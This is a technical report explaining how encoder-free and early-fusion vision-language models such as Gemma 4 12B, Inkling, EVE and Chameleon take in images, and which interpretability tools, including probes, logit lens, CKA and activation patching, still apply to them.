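# Interpreting multimodal models that have no separate vision encoder

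## How do vision-language models usually work, and how are they studied?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text, such as a caption or the answer to a question about a photograph. Most of these models join two separately trained networks. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers) that describe its content, and a language model takes in those vectors along with the words of the question and writes the answer. Interpretability research examines the numbers inside such a model to find out how it arrives at an answer, and much of it assumes the model has a vision encoder. Since 2023, developers have also released models without one, in which a single network handles pixels and words together. It is not obvious which existing methods still work on these models.

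### The language model

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary), looks up a vector for each token, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, an output layer converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The model picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

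Each layer makes two additions to each vector. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the sequence. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the step as follows, leaving out normalisation and bias terms:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

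Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the attention output and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the MLP output. Because layers only add, the vector at a position is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers wrote. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, and what one layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. The residual stream has the same width at every depth, so researchers can apply the same measurement at layer 3 and at layer 30.

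Attention needs one more formula, because some of the tools below interfere with it. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a table of weights:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M\right)$$

The entry $A_{rc}$ is the share that position $r$ takes from position $c$. $Q$ and $K$ are two linear projections of the residual stream, $d_h$ is the width of the head, and $M$ is a mask. Where $M$ is minus infinity, $A_{rc}$ is zero and position $r$ takes nothing from position $c$. Language models use the mask to stop every position from drawing on later ones, so the order of the prompt matters. If the image comes before the question, the question's positions can draw on the image's positions, but not the other way round.

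### One image through an adapter-based model

The most common design, the adapter-based model, joins a pretrained vision encoder to a pretrained language model with a small connector. LLaVA, an open model from 2023, is the standard example. A user might give such a model a 640 by 480 pixel photograph and ask, "What animal is on the sofa?" *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (Dong and Crisan, 2025) describes the steps that follow. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) provides realistic sizes, using the vision encoder SigLIP 2 as a representative case.

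Software first cuts the photograph into 1,200 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so each patch is a list of 768 numbers. The vision encoder, a transformer with 27 layers, turns each list into a vector of 1,152 numbers. Inside the encoder, the patches exchange information by attention, so the vector for a patch of fur can reflect the whole cat. The usual encoders, CLIP and SigLIP, were trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Their output therefore already has some relation to words before it reaches a language model.

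The connector then merges each two-by-two block of patches, which leaves 300 vectors, and projects these to the width of the language model's residual stream. Each resulting vector is a visual token, one position in the input sequence that stands for a piece of the image. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) notes that LLaVA's connector is even simpler, either a linear projection or a very small network. The visual tokens join the tokens of the question in a single sequence, usually with special boundary tokens that mark the start or end of the image. The language model then runs every position through the same layers. Its attention heads carry information from the visual tokens to the text positions, and the last position produces "cat".

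After joining the parts, some developers train only the connector, while others retrain everything. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes vision encoders that stayed frozen throughout pre-training. Some encoder-based models are not adapter-based in this sense. In Flamingo, for example, the encoder's vectors enter through extra attention layers inside the language model instead of joining the input sequence.

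### The encoder's output as a fixed boundary

All the information the language model receives about the image passes through the encoder's output. The encoder processes the image without the question, so its output is the same whatever the user asks. A researcher can compute this output once, store it and examine what it contains. Comparison is also easy, because encoders such as CLIP are standalone models with their own research literature. Researchers can also intervene at this point by replacing one image's vectors with another's, which removes all information about the original image from the language model's input.

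In *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, Ogata and Nakashima (2026) fed images of 31 concepts to several models and tested how well a simple classifier could name the concept from the vectors at the language model's input. The classifier was right 94.2% of the time for Qwen3-VL, which has a vision encoder, and 8.4% of the time for Gemma 4 12B, which has none. Guessing would give about 3%. Qwen3-VL has largely recognised the object before its language model starts, so researchers can study separately how the language model uses the result. In Gemma 4 12B, recognition and use happen in the same stack of layers, so researchers have to find out where one ends and the other begins, if there is a clear border at all.

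### Tools that show information is present

It is easy to confuse whether information is present in a model's activations (the vectors and other intermediate values it computes) with whether the model uses that information for its answer. The colour of the sofa may be readable from a visual token and still make no difference to the word "cat".

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to test what information they contain. The classifier that Ogata and Nakashima used is one. They averaged the residual stream over all the visual tokens of an image to get a single vector $z$, and at each layer they fitted

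$$f(z) = Wz + b$$

with one output per concept. Three quarters of their 1,240 images served for fitting and the rest for scoring. A high score on the held-out images shows that the information is present, and in a form simple enough for a linear function to read. It does not show use. Teaching material from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, adds that a probe needs labels chosen in advance and may not reflect the model's own workings. A flexible probe can also memorise the task with little help from the activations. Dang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models*, point to control tasks as a check: train the same probe on arbitrary labels, and distrust it if it does almost as well.

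The logit lens needs no labels and no training. It takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the model's own output layer $\delta$ to it, as if the model had stopped there:

$$p_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\delta(x_i^{\ell})\right)$$

Geva and colleagues applied the lens to GPT-2 at layer 40 of 48, on the last token of "Iron Man", and found "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Avenger" among the top tokens. With an image of a cat, one would apply the lens at a visual token that covers the cat and check whether "cat" ranks high. A sensible word is evidence that the information is present in a form close to the model's vocabulary, but not that the model uses it. A nonsensical result is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since early layers often hold information in a form that the output layer cannot decode.

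CKA, short for centered kernel alignment, compares two sets of representations of the same inputs. Put one network's vectors for a set of images into the rows of a matrix $X$ and another network's vectors for the same images into $Y$, subtract the mean from each column, and compute

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

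where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (the same arrangement, up to rotation and scale). If both networks place two cats close together and a lorry far away, the score tends to be high, even if one network spends 1,152 numbers on an image and the other 4,096. Both sets can also come from a single network: Harwath and colleagues compare a model's vectors for the same image when different text accompanies it. As evidence, CKA is the least specific of these tools. It shows that two arrangements are alike, without showing which information makes them alike, let alone whether the model uses it.

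A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into parts that a person might be able to name. It is a separate network with a large dictionary of features, usually many more than the activation has dimensions. It encodes an activation $x$ as a list of feature strengths $f$ and rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

In the basic version, training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$, the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero. A researcher then looks through the images or texts that activate a feature and names it, for example "striped fur". If the name is right, an active feature shows that the information is present. To show that the model uses this information, the researcher has to change the feature and see whether the answer changes.

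### Tools that show the model uses it

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with the saved one. If this makes "Paris" more likely relative to "Rome", the activation carries information about the landmark that the model uses. The same procedure works with images, for example by asking the same question about a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog. The patched activation can be as large as the residual stream at a whole layer or as small as a single sparse autoencoder feature.

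Researchers score the result in several ways. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) measures the overlap between two output distributions, $\sum_i \min(p_i, q_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ for the image that supplied the activation and $q_i$ is its probability in the patched run. A score of 1 means the patch fully reproduced the other image's output distribution.

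The direction of copying determines what a patching experiment tests. Copying an activation from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying from a corrupted run into a clean one tests whether it is necessary. If two components must both work to produce the answer, restoring only one changes nothing, so a test of sufficiency misses both, but a test of necessity finds each. If either component can replace the other, a test of sufficiency finds each and a test of necessity misses both. Heimersheim and Nanda report that language models do contain such backups. Patching also tests only what differs between the two prompts, so swapping a cat for a dog will not reveal components that detect that an animal is present.

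Some researchers overwrite activations with random noise instead of using a second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer a second prompt, partly because results with noise depend heavily on its strength.

Attention knockout tests a route between positions. To stop position $r$ from drawing on position $c$ at some layer, Geva and colleagues set

$$M_{rc} = -\infty$$

in every attention head of that layer, and measure how far the probability of the model's original answer falls. They worked with sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". In GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, cutting the last position off from the subject of the sentence over a window of middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Serra and colleagues apply the same block between text positions and visual tokens.

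A large drop shows that the model uses the direct route at those layers. A small drop is harder to interpret, since the information may have crossed at an earlier layer or may travel through a third position. Attention knockout also assumes that only attention moves information between positions. This is true of a standard transformer, but not of Inkling, one of the 2026 models without a vision encoder. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) describes short convolutions in Inkling that mix each position with a few before it, and attention knockout does not block these.

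### Models without a vision encoder

In this report, an early-fusion model uses one transformer to process image and text together from the first layer, with no pretrained semantic vision encoder before it. Ogata and Nakashima divide these models into two groups. Encoder-free models, such as Fuyu, EVE and Gemma 4 12B, project patches of pixels directly into the transformer. Chameleon and Emu3 instead use an image tokenizer, which replaces each piece of the image with an entry from a fixed codebook. The transformer handles these entries, called discrete image tokens, much as it handles words.

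The idea of building models without a separate vision encoder is a few years old, and the main doubt was how well they would perform. *From Pixels to Words* (2025), which introduced an early-fusion model called NEO, cites earlier experiments as evidence that such models rapidly approach the performance of encoder-based ones when given enough data and trained in stages. A follow-up with the same main title, *From Pixels to Words* (2026), says that Fuyu and EVE established that the design is feasible and that NEO substantially narrowed the performance gap.

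The question became practical in 2026 because strong models without a separate vision encoder appeared with open weights. On MMMU Pro, a test of college-level questions about images, Google DeepMind reports 69.1% for Gemma 4 12B, compared with 73.8% and 76.9% for the 26B and 31B models, which have vision encoders. The missing encoder may not be the reason for the gap, since the 12B model also trails the 26B model by 5.4 points on MMLU Pro, a text-only test. That is slightly more than the 4.7-point gap between them on MMMU Pro.

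Inkling is far larger, with 975 billion parameters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that it scores 73.5% on MMMU Pro, against 75.0% for the open model Kimi K2.5. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Kimi K2.5 as using a vision encoder. On CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, Inkling scores slightly higher than Kimi K2.5, 78.1% to 77.5%. The newer Kimi K2.6 beats Inkling on both tests. Closed models score higher still, up to 84.2% on MMMU Pro in the same model card, but outsiders cannot inspect their activations.

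Anyone can download Inkling and Gemma 4 12B and apply the tools above to them. Inkling needs a cluster of processors, but Gemma 4 12B runs on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, according to Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*. Google says it dropped the separate encoders to reduce delay and memory use. Other developers have the same reasons to drop them, so more models of this kind are likely.

### Terms that differ between papers

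Researchers use the same terms for different designs. Dong and Crisan call LLaVA an early-fusion model because it joins image and text at the input of the language model. They contrast it with "deep fusion", where image features enter through extra attention layers, as in Flamingo. An and colleagues call LLaVA late fusion, place Qwen3-VL under "mid-fusion", and reserve "early fusion" for models such as Chameleon. A paper on "early-fusion models" may therefore be about models with a CLIP encoder, and its results may not apply to Chameleon or Gemma 4 12B.

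The term "native" is used even less consistently. Serra and colleagues reserve it for models trained from scratch on images and text that can also generate both. This includes Chameleon and Emu3 but excludes Gemma 4 12B, which outputs only text. *From Pixels to Words* uses the term for models without a separate vision encoder. An and colleagues count Qwen3-VL as native even though it has an encoder, and Google DeepMind describes the whole Gemma 4 family as natively multimodal, although most of its models have frozen encoders.

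Sources use the word "encoder" differently. Thinking Machines Lab writes that Inkling has a "hierarchical patch encoder", which Hugging Face describes as a few linear layers that produce one vector per patch. This is very different from a pretrained vision transformer, and Harwath and colleagues class Inkling as encoder-free.

In this report, "vision encoder" always means a separate network, usually a vision transformer such as CLIP or SigLIP, that turns an image into feature vectors before the language model receives it. Any model that has one is encoder-based. LLaVA, for example, is both encoder-based and adapter-based, but not early fusion. "Encoder-free" is a narrower term than "early fusion". It covers Fuyu, EVE, Gemma 4 12B and Inkling, but not Chameleon and Emu3, which depend on a separately trained image tokenizer.

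## How does an image enter a model that has no vision encoder?

Text tokens enter a transformer through an embedding table, which holds one vector for each entry in the vocabulary. Pixels come without a vocabulary. Encoder-free models therefore compute the first vector at a position from the pixel values of a patch, sometimes with a single matrix, while Chameleon and Emu3 look it up by the number of a discrete image token. At position $i$, the residual stream starts as one of

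$$x_i^0 = W p_i + b \qquad \text{or} \qquad x_i^0 = E_{k_i}$$

In the formula on the left, $p_i$ is the list of pixel values in a patch, and the model learns $W$ and $b$ during training. In the formula on the right, $k_i$ is the index of an image piece in the vocabulary, and $E$ is the embedding table.

### Raw patches in Fuyu, SOLO and EVE

Adept released Fuyu-8B in 2023, and its front end is little more than the formula on the left. According to the *Fuyu-8B Model Card*, the model is a standard decoder-only transformer, and a linear projection feeds image patches into its first layer. Adept removed the position embeddings that image models normally have and treats the patches like a sequence of text tokens, which lets Fuyu accept images of any resolution. Attention among the patches is causal, as it is for words, so a patch cannot use information from later patches, whereas in CLIP every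 patch can use information from every other.

SOLO, a later research model, has much the same design. *Pixel-SAIL* (2025) describes SOLO's front end as a simple projection layer whose output joins the text tokens. It also reports that a plain model of this type struggled to identify which object a marked region of an image referred to. The paper attributes this to the model summarising the object from patch embeddings, which hold little semantic information. This fits the low probe score for Gemma 4 12B's input vectors described earlier.

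EVE, described in *Unveiling Encoder-Free Vision-Language Models* (Diao, Cui and colleagues, 2024), has a somewhat larger front end. A convolution with a stride of 14 pixels turns the image into vectors, and a pooling step averages these in two-by-two groups, so each visual token stands for about 28 by 28 pixels. A small attention layer lets each averaged vector recover detail from its own group. Another attention layer builds one special token from all the patches and places it at the start of the image. A newline token marks the end of each row, and a two-layer feed-forward network completes the conversion.

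Removing either attention layer made the results only marginally worse. The special token still matters for studying EVE because it holds a summary of the whole image before the first transformer layer, so some information crosses between patches outside the transformer.

### One photograph through Gemma 4 12B

Take the 640 by 480 photograph of the cat again. Gemma 4 models resize every image to fit a budget of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 visual tokens. Google DeepMind gives the rule. For an image of height $H$ and width $W$ and a budget of $N$ tokens, the software multiplies both sides by

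$$f = \sqrt{\frac{N \cdot 48^2}{H W}}$$

and then rounds each side down to a multiple of 48. With the default budget of 280, $f$ is about 1.45 for the cat photograph. This gives 927 by 696 pixels, and rounding brings it to 912 by 672. The software thus enlarges the photograph and cuts it into 19 × 14 = 266 patches. A 12-megapixel photograph of the same shape also ends up at 912 by 672, which is about 5% of its original pixels.

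Hugging Face's *Gemma4 Unified*, the documentation of the model's code, describes how the model turns patches into tokens. Each patch has 48 × 48 pixels with three colour values each, or 6,912 numbers. The model normalises these numbers, multiplies them by a matrix to get 3,840 numbers (the width of the residual stream), and normalises again. It then encodes the patch's position by adding two vectors, one from a table of horizontal coordinates and one from a table of vertical coordinates. After further normalisation and a final linear projection, the 266 visual tokens enter the sequence between a begin-of-image token and an end-of-image token.

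Google DeepMind says this module has 35 million parameters and replaces a 550-million-parameter vision encoder. Grootendorst explains in *A Visual Guide to Gemma 4 12B* that most of these parameters are in the matrix, which has 6,912 × 3,840, or about 26.5 million. The position tables have 1,120 rows each and add 8.6 million, for a total of 35.1 million. The final linear projection described in the documentation would add about 14.7 million more, so the published figure seems to leave it out.

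None of these steps moves information between patches. A patch of 48 by 48 pixels might contain an ear or only fur, so the transformer has to do any recognition that needs several patches. It can learn to do this well. *The Scalability of Simplicity* (2025) reports that the trained transformer in a similar model, SAIL, can itself serve as a vision encoder.

The attention mask determines which image patches can attend to each other. Hugging Face's code for Gemma 4 12B has a setting that lets visual tokens attend to each other in both directions while text stays causal. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* uses the same kind of mask in its main encoder-free models. This mask lets the first patch of an image attend to the last, which is impossible in Fuyu.

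### Inkling's small network

Inkling has a small MLP between the pixels and the transformer. According to Hugging Face, each of the MLP's layers merges neighbouring pixels into larger pieces. Sebastian Raschka counts four layers and gives the width of the residual stream as 6,144. Thinking Machines Lab recommends images at least 40 pixels wide and high, which suggests patches of 40 by 40 pixels, but the model card does not include the patch size.

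Several layers with nonlinear steps between them can compute features that a single matrix cannot. If a linear projection responds to an edge that is dark on the left and bright on the right, its response changes sign when the edge is reversed. A nonlinear network can detect the edge in either case. Inkling's front end may therefore pass on simple visual features where Gemma's passes on weighted sums of pixels, although Inkling's still processes each patch separately.

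For its benchmarks, Thinking Machines Lab doubled the long edge of small images, up to a limit of 2,048 pixels. The cat photograph would become 1,280 by 960 pixels and, with patches of 40 by 40 pixels, would produce 768 visual tokens, nearly three times as many as in Gemma. In 55 of Inkling's 66 layers, attention reaches back only 512 positions, so the tokens of a question placed after the image cannot attend directly to the top of the picture in those layers.

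### What can a raw patch lose?

Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the patch input of *EVEv2*, the successor to EVE, as lossless. Its visual tokens have enough dimensions to make this possible. EVEv2 uses two convolutions with strides of 16 and 2, so each token represents 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, and has 3,584 dimensions. If Inkling's patches are 40 by 40 pixels, its tokens are also large enough, with 6,144 dimensions for 4,800 numbers.

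Gemma 4 12B's projection discards some of the pixel information in each patch. It is a linear map from 6,912 to 3,840 dimensions, so it sends at least 3,072 independent patterns of pixel change to zero. Two patches that differ only by such a pattern produce the same visual token. This may matter little in practice, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and training can use the available dimensions for common patterns and discard fine noise. But if Gemma misreads small print, the cause may be the resizing or the projection, in which case examining the transformer's layers would not reveal it.

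The first normalisation could matter more. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean of its input and divides by the standard deviation. This removes overall brightness and contrast from the raw pixels of a patch. If Gemma's code follows the standard definition, a plain black patch and a plain white patch at the same position give identical visual tokens, and the model can tell them apart only by using nearby patches that contain an edge. An easy test is to compare the vectors that enter the first layer for a plain dark grey image and a plain light grey one.

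### How an image tokenizer picks its codes

Models that represent images as discrete tokens first pass each image through a separate network, the image tokenizer. *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024) describes Chameleon's tokenizer as a modified VQGAN, a type of network that learns to compress and rebuild images. Chameleon's developers trained it from scratch on licensed images at 512 by 512 pixels.

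An encoding network first turns the image into a grid of 32 by 32 vectors $z_i$, each with 256 numbers. The tokenizer also has a codebook of 8,192 vectors $c_j$ of the same length. For every cell of the grid, it picks the nearest one:

$$k_i = \arg\min_{j} \lVert z_i - c_j \rVert$$

This step is called vector quantization. A decoding network then rebuilds the picture from the chosen codebook vectors. In the standard recipe, training minimises

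$$\lVert p - \hat{p} \rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert \mathrm{sg}(z_i) - c_{k_i} \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_i \lVert z_i - \mathrm{sg}(c_{k_i}) \rVert^2$$

where $p$ is the original image, $\hat{p}$ is the rebuilt one, and $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the value as a constant. The first term rewards a faithful copy. The second moves each chosen codebook vector towards the encoding network's output, and the third keeps that output close to the codebook. VQGANs add a network that tries to tell rebuilt images from real ones, which pushes the tokenizer towards sharper pictures.

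The transformer receives only the 1,024 code numbers. *MoMa* (2024), which builds on Chameleon, gives its vocabulary size as 65,536 entries, including the 8,192 image codes. Chameleon looks up each code in its own embedding table instead of using the tokenizer's 256-number vectors. Two codes for nearly identical patches can therefore start training with unrelated embeddings, and the transformer has to learn from data that they are alike.

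Since image codes are part of the vocabulary, the model's output layer can predict them as it predicts words. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) reports that Chameleon generates an image by outputting 1,024 image tokens, which a decoder turns into pixels. Fuyu, EVE, Gemma 4 12B and Inkling have no image codes in their vocabularies and output only text. However, image generation doesn't require discrete tokens, and An and colleagues list Transfusion as an early-fusion model that outputs images without them.

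Emu3 and Emu3.5, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, use the same method on a larger scale. *Emu3.5* (2025) describes a codebook of 131,072 entries, which makes up almost half of the model's vocabulary of 282,926. Each code stands for a 16 by 16 pixel area, as in Chameleon, so a 512 by 512 image becomes 1,024 tokens. Emu3 uses four times as many tokens for the same image.

### How much can a code carry?

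A 512 by 512 image with three colours and 8 bits per value takes up 6,291,456 bits. Chameleon's transformer receives it as 1,024 tokens, each one of 8,192 possible codes. Because 8,192 is $2^{13}$, each token carries at most 13 bits, so the transformer receives at most 1,024 × 13 = 13,312 bits, about one for every 473 bits of pixels. Emu3.5 has 16 times as many codes, but this adds only four bits per token, which raises the maximum to 17,408 bits for the same number of tokens.

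The ratio overstates the loss because photographs are highly redundant, but the lost detail cannot be recovered. If two images produce the same 1,024 codes, no later layer in Chameleon can distinguish them. A raw-patch model can also fail to distinguish two patches, but its visual tokens vary continuously, so they can preserve far more small differences.

Text and faces seem to lose the most detail. Emu3.5 reports that its optional second decoder, a diffusion model that produces images from the same codes at twice the resolution, improves these two in particular. This does not prove that the codes contained the missing detail, because a diffusion model can also fill in plausible detail that was never in the original.

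Diao, Li and colleagues compared both routes with a vision encoder by building three models on the language model Vicuna-7B: one with CLIP, one with a discrete tokenizer and one with raw patches. The CLIP version led at first. As the training data grew, the raw-patch version narrowed the gap, but the discrete version remained behind. This result is a reason for caution about adding image codes to a finished language model. It is less informative about Chameleon, which trained on codes and text together from the start, whereas Vicuna had learned language without image codes. The researchers also kept the tokenizer frozen while they trained the CLIP encoder further.

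### Is an image tokenizer an encoder?

An image tokenizer is a vision encoder in the engineering sense. It is a trained network that runs before the transformer, and its output, like CLIP's, does not depend on the question. It can also be comparable in size to a conventional vision encoder. Emu3.5's tokenizer has 455 million parameters, and the encoder that Gemma 4 12B omits has 550 million.

CLIP's training on captions tends to give two cats similar vectors even if one is black and the other white. A tokenizer such as Chameleon's learns to reproduce pixels, so it may treat a black cat as having more in common with a black cushion than with a white cat. The transformer still has to do most of the recognition, which is why this report counts Chameleon and Emu3 as early-fusion models.

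Emu3.5 is a harder case. When training its tokenizer, the developers also trained the decoding network's intermediate outputs to match features from SigLIP. Their stated aim was to enrich the semantic information in the tokens. The decoding network receives only the codes, so this training favours codes from which SigLIP's features can be predicted. SigLIP does not run when the finished model processes an image, but some of what it learned may reach the transformer through the codes.

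How much information about an image's concepts the input embeddings already carry is an open question. Training the same concept classifier on the input embeddings of Chameleon and Emu3.5 and comparing the scores could help to answer it. Without this check, good object recognition in Emu3.5's first layers would be weak evidence that a transformer can learn to recognize objects by itself, because the embeddings might already encode them.

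### Encoders that take part only in training

EVE has no vision encoder when it answers questions, but it had one as a teacher. During training, CLIP processed the same images, and an extra module compared its output with EVE's own activations. The module collected the visual tokens' activations from every fourth layer, arranged them in a grid, and pooled them to the size of CLIP's grid. An attention layer combined the different depths into one vector $u_j$ per grid cell. With $v_j$ for CLIP's vector at the same cell and $n$ for the number of cells, the training objective was in essence

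$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\left\lVert \frac{u_j}{\lVert u_j \rVert} - \frac{v_j}{\lVert v_j \rVert} \right\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next word. After training, the developers removed both CLIP and the extra module.

The teacher mattered less as the data grew. At 24 million training images, Diao, Cui and colleagues found a difference of only 0.3 to 0.8% between models trained with and without it. But encoders also influenced EVE through its training data. Two encoder-based models, Emu2 and LLaVA-1.5, generated the captions for the training images, and the researchers chose some of those images by clustering features from another encoder, EVA-CLIP.

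EVEv2 dropped the feature matching. Its developers concluded that a large set of good captions can replace it, and they generated theirs with a system based on LLaVA-1.6. EVEv2 therefore still learned from an encoder-based model's descriptions of images, even though no encoder supervised its activations.

This history limits what a comparison with CLIP can show. If EVE's middle layers have a high CKA score with CLIP, the obvious explanation is that EVE was trained to resemble it. The same score in a model with no teacher would be much more interesting. Gemma 4 12B looks like such a model, since Google DeepMind describes no teacher encoder for it. There is some doubt because Hugging Face's documentation calls the original 16-pixel patches "teacher" patches, but the word may refer only to the patch size in the other Gemma 4 models.

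Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines built Inkling from scratch but used data from existing open models in the final training phase. One of those models, Kimi K2.5, has a vision encoder, though the data may not have involved images.

Other designs keep encoder-like layers in the finished model. HoVLE and HaploVL first pass images and text through a shared module that maps them into a common space. According to *From Pixels to Words*, developers have derived such modules from the layers of language models or vision encoders. If the layers come from a vision encoder, whether the model is "encoder-free" depends mostly on where one draws the boundary. *From Pixels to Words* also criticizes these modules for neglecting the differences between images and text. Its own model, NEO, instead projects images of any resolution into a continuous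 space and fuses them with text early.

### Starting from a language model, and separate weights

EVE's transformer began as Vicuna-7B, which was already trained on language but not on images. Because a new front end at first sends such a model little more than noise, Diao, Cui and colleagues trained the front end and the teacher module first, with Vicuna frozen, and then unfroze everything. Without this first stage, doubling the pre-training data from 4 to 8 million images lowered accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, from 64.6% to 50.2%. With it, the same doubling raised accuracy from 69.4% to 71.2%.

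EVE also lost some of its language ability as it learned to process images. Its score on ScienceQA, a test that relies heavily on text knowledge, dropped from 65.3% to 63.0% during training. Diao, Li and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring how far the weights had moved from those of the original language model. The weights changed only slightly in the model with a vision encoder but extensively in the encoder-free one, most of all in its normalisation layers.

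They responded by giving visual tokens their own weights. At each position of EVEv2, the model checks whether the token is visual or textual, written $u_i \in \{v, t\}$, and uses the matching set:

$$Q_i = x_i W_Q^{u_i}, \qquad K_i = x_i W_K^{u_i}, \qquad V_i = x_i W_V^{u_i}$$

The normalisation layers and feed-forward networks also come in two versions. Attention runs over the whole sequence, so word tokens can still use information from image patches. Each token passes through only one set of weights, so the model does the same amount of computation as an ordinary transformer, though it needs more memory.

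EVEv2's visual weights started as copies of the weights in the language model Qwen2.5. The early training stages updated only the front end and then the visual weights, while Qwen2.5 stayed frozen. Later stages trained everything together. EVEv2 thus works as one transformer in its attention and residual stream, but has nearly enough parameters for two.

Mono-InternVL separates only part of the network by modality, using a mixture-of-experts design. *MoMa* similarly adds experts for each modality to a Chameleon-type model, which uses discrete tokens. Inkling also uses experts, with 256 in most layers, but a learned router chooses them for each token, so visual and text tokens can use the same experts.

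These choices determine where a shared concept could be found. In a fully shared network, a single neuron might respond both to a picture of a cat and to the word "cat". EVEv2's feed-forward neurons cannot do this, because each processes only image tokens or only text tokens. Any shared concept in EVEv2 would have to appear as a direction in the residual stream.

### The models side by side

Two entries in the table below are uncertain because a model can share a language model's architecture without using its trained weights. Diao, Cui and colleagues list Persimmon-8B as Fuyu's language model, but Fuyu may have used only its architecture. They also note that Adept did not disclose Fuyu's training data. Emu3.5 has a similar architecture to the language model Qwen3 and reuses a Qwen text tokenizer, but this does not show that it uses Qwen3's weights.

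"From scratch" refers to the transformer, since Chameleon, Emu3 and Emu3.5 all depend on a separately trained tokenizer.

| Model | Front end | Starting point | Encoder used in training | Image output | Weights for image and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuyu-8B | Linear projection of patches | Unclear | Undisclosed | No | Shared |
| EVE | Convolution, pooling, small attention layers | Vicuna-7B | CLIP as teacher; captions from encoder-based models | No | Shared |
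| EVEv2 | Two convolutions | Qwen2.5 | No teacher; captions from an encoder-based model | No | Separate |
| Mono-InternVL | Patch embedding | Pretrained language model | No teacher | No | Partly separate |
| Gemma 4 12B | Linear projection of 48×48 patches | From scratch | None described | No | Shared |
| Inkling | Four-layer MLP on patches | From scratch | None described; some data from Kimi K2.5 | No | Shared, with routed experts |
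| Chameleon | Tokenizer with 8,192 codes | From scratch | None besides the tokenizer | Yes | Shared |
| Emu3 | Tokenizer, four times as many tokens as Emu3.5 | From scratch | None besides the tokenizer | Yes | Shared |
| Emu3.5 | Tokenizer with 131,072 codes | Unclear | SigLIP, in training the tokenizer | Yes | Shared |

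## What do interpretability methods assume when a separate encoder exists?

Most experiments on the inner workings of vision-language models use adapter-based models, especially LLaVA. These experiments rely on assumptions that seemed safe when almost every model had a vision encoder. Five of these assumptions matter most when applying the methods to other models. None holds perfectly even with an encoder, so if one fails in Gemma 4 12B, the missing encoder may not be the cause.

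### The image is already semantic when it reaches the language model

CLIP learned from captions, so researchers tend to treat each visual token as a description of part of the image. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence against this assumption. It studied LiMBeR-BEIT, an existing model that joins the language model GPT-J to BEIT, a vision encoder trained on images alone. A single linear layer connects the two, and its training left GPT-J's weights unchanged. For 1,000 photographs, the researchers found the five vocabulary entries nearest to each visual token and scored them with CLIPScore, a measure of how well a text fits an image. These words scored 19.17, practically the same as words near random vectors (19.22) and far below nouns from human descriptions (27.89). The researchers concluded that the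 translation into language happens inside the language model.

In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that about 40% of the visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP as its vision encoder, hardly change from one image to the next. Most of these are what they call dead tokens, which also receive little attention. Removing the dead tokens raised LLaVA's average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, mainly through better results at locating objects. Removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. The remaining 60% of tokens carry the information about the image.

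Fan and colleagues tested how much information one token can hold by drawing objects small enough to fit inside a single patch. The model recognised only six objects in a set of 30 images, but it also gave the right colour and number for five of the six. A token can therefore hold several facts at once, although the sample is small and most of the objects were too hard for the model to recognise.

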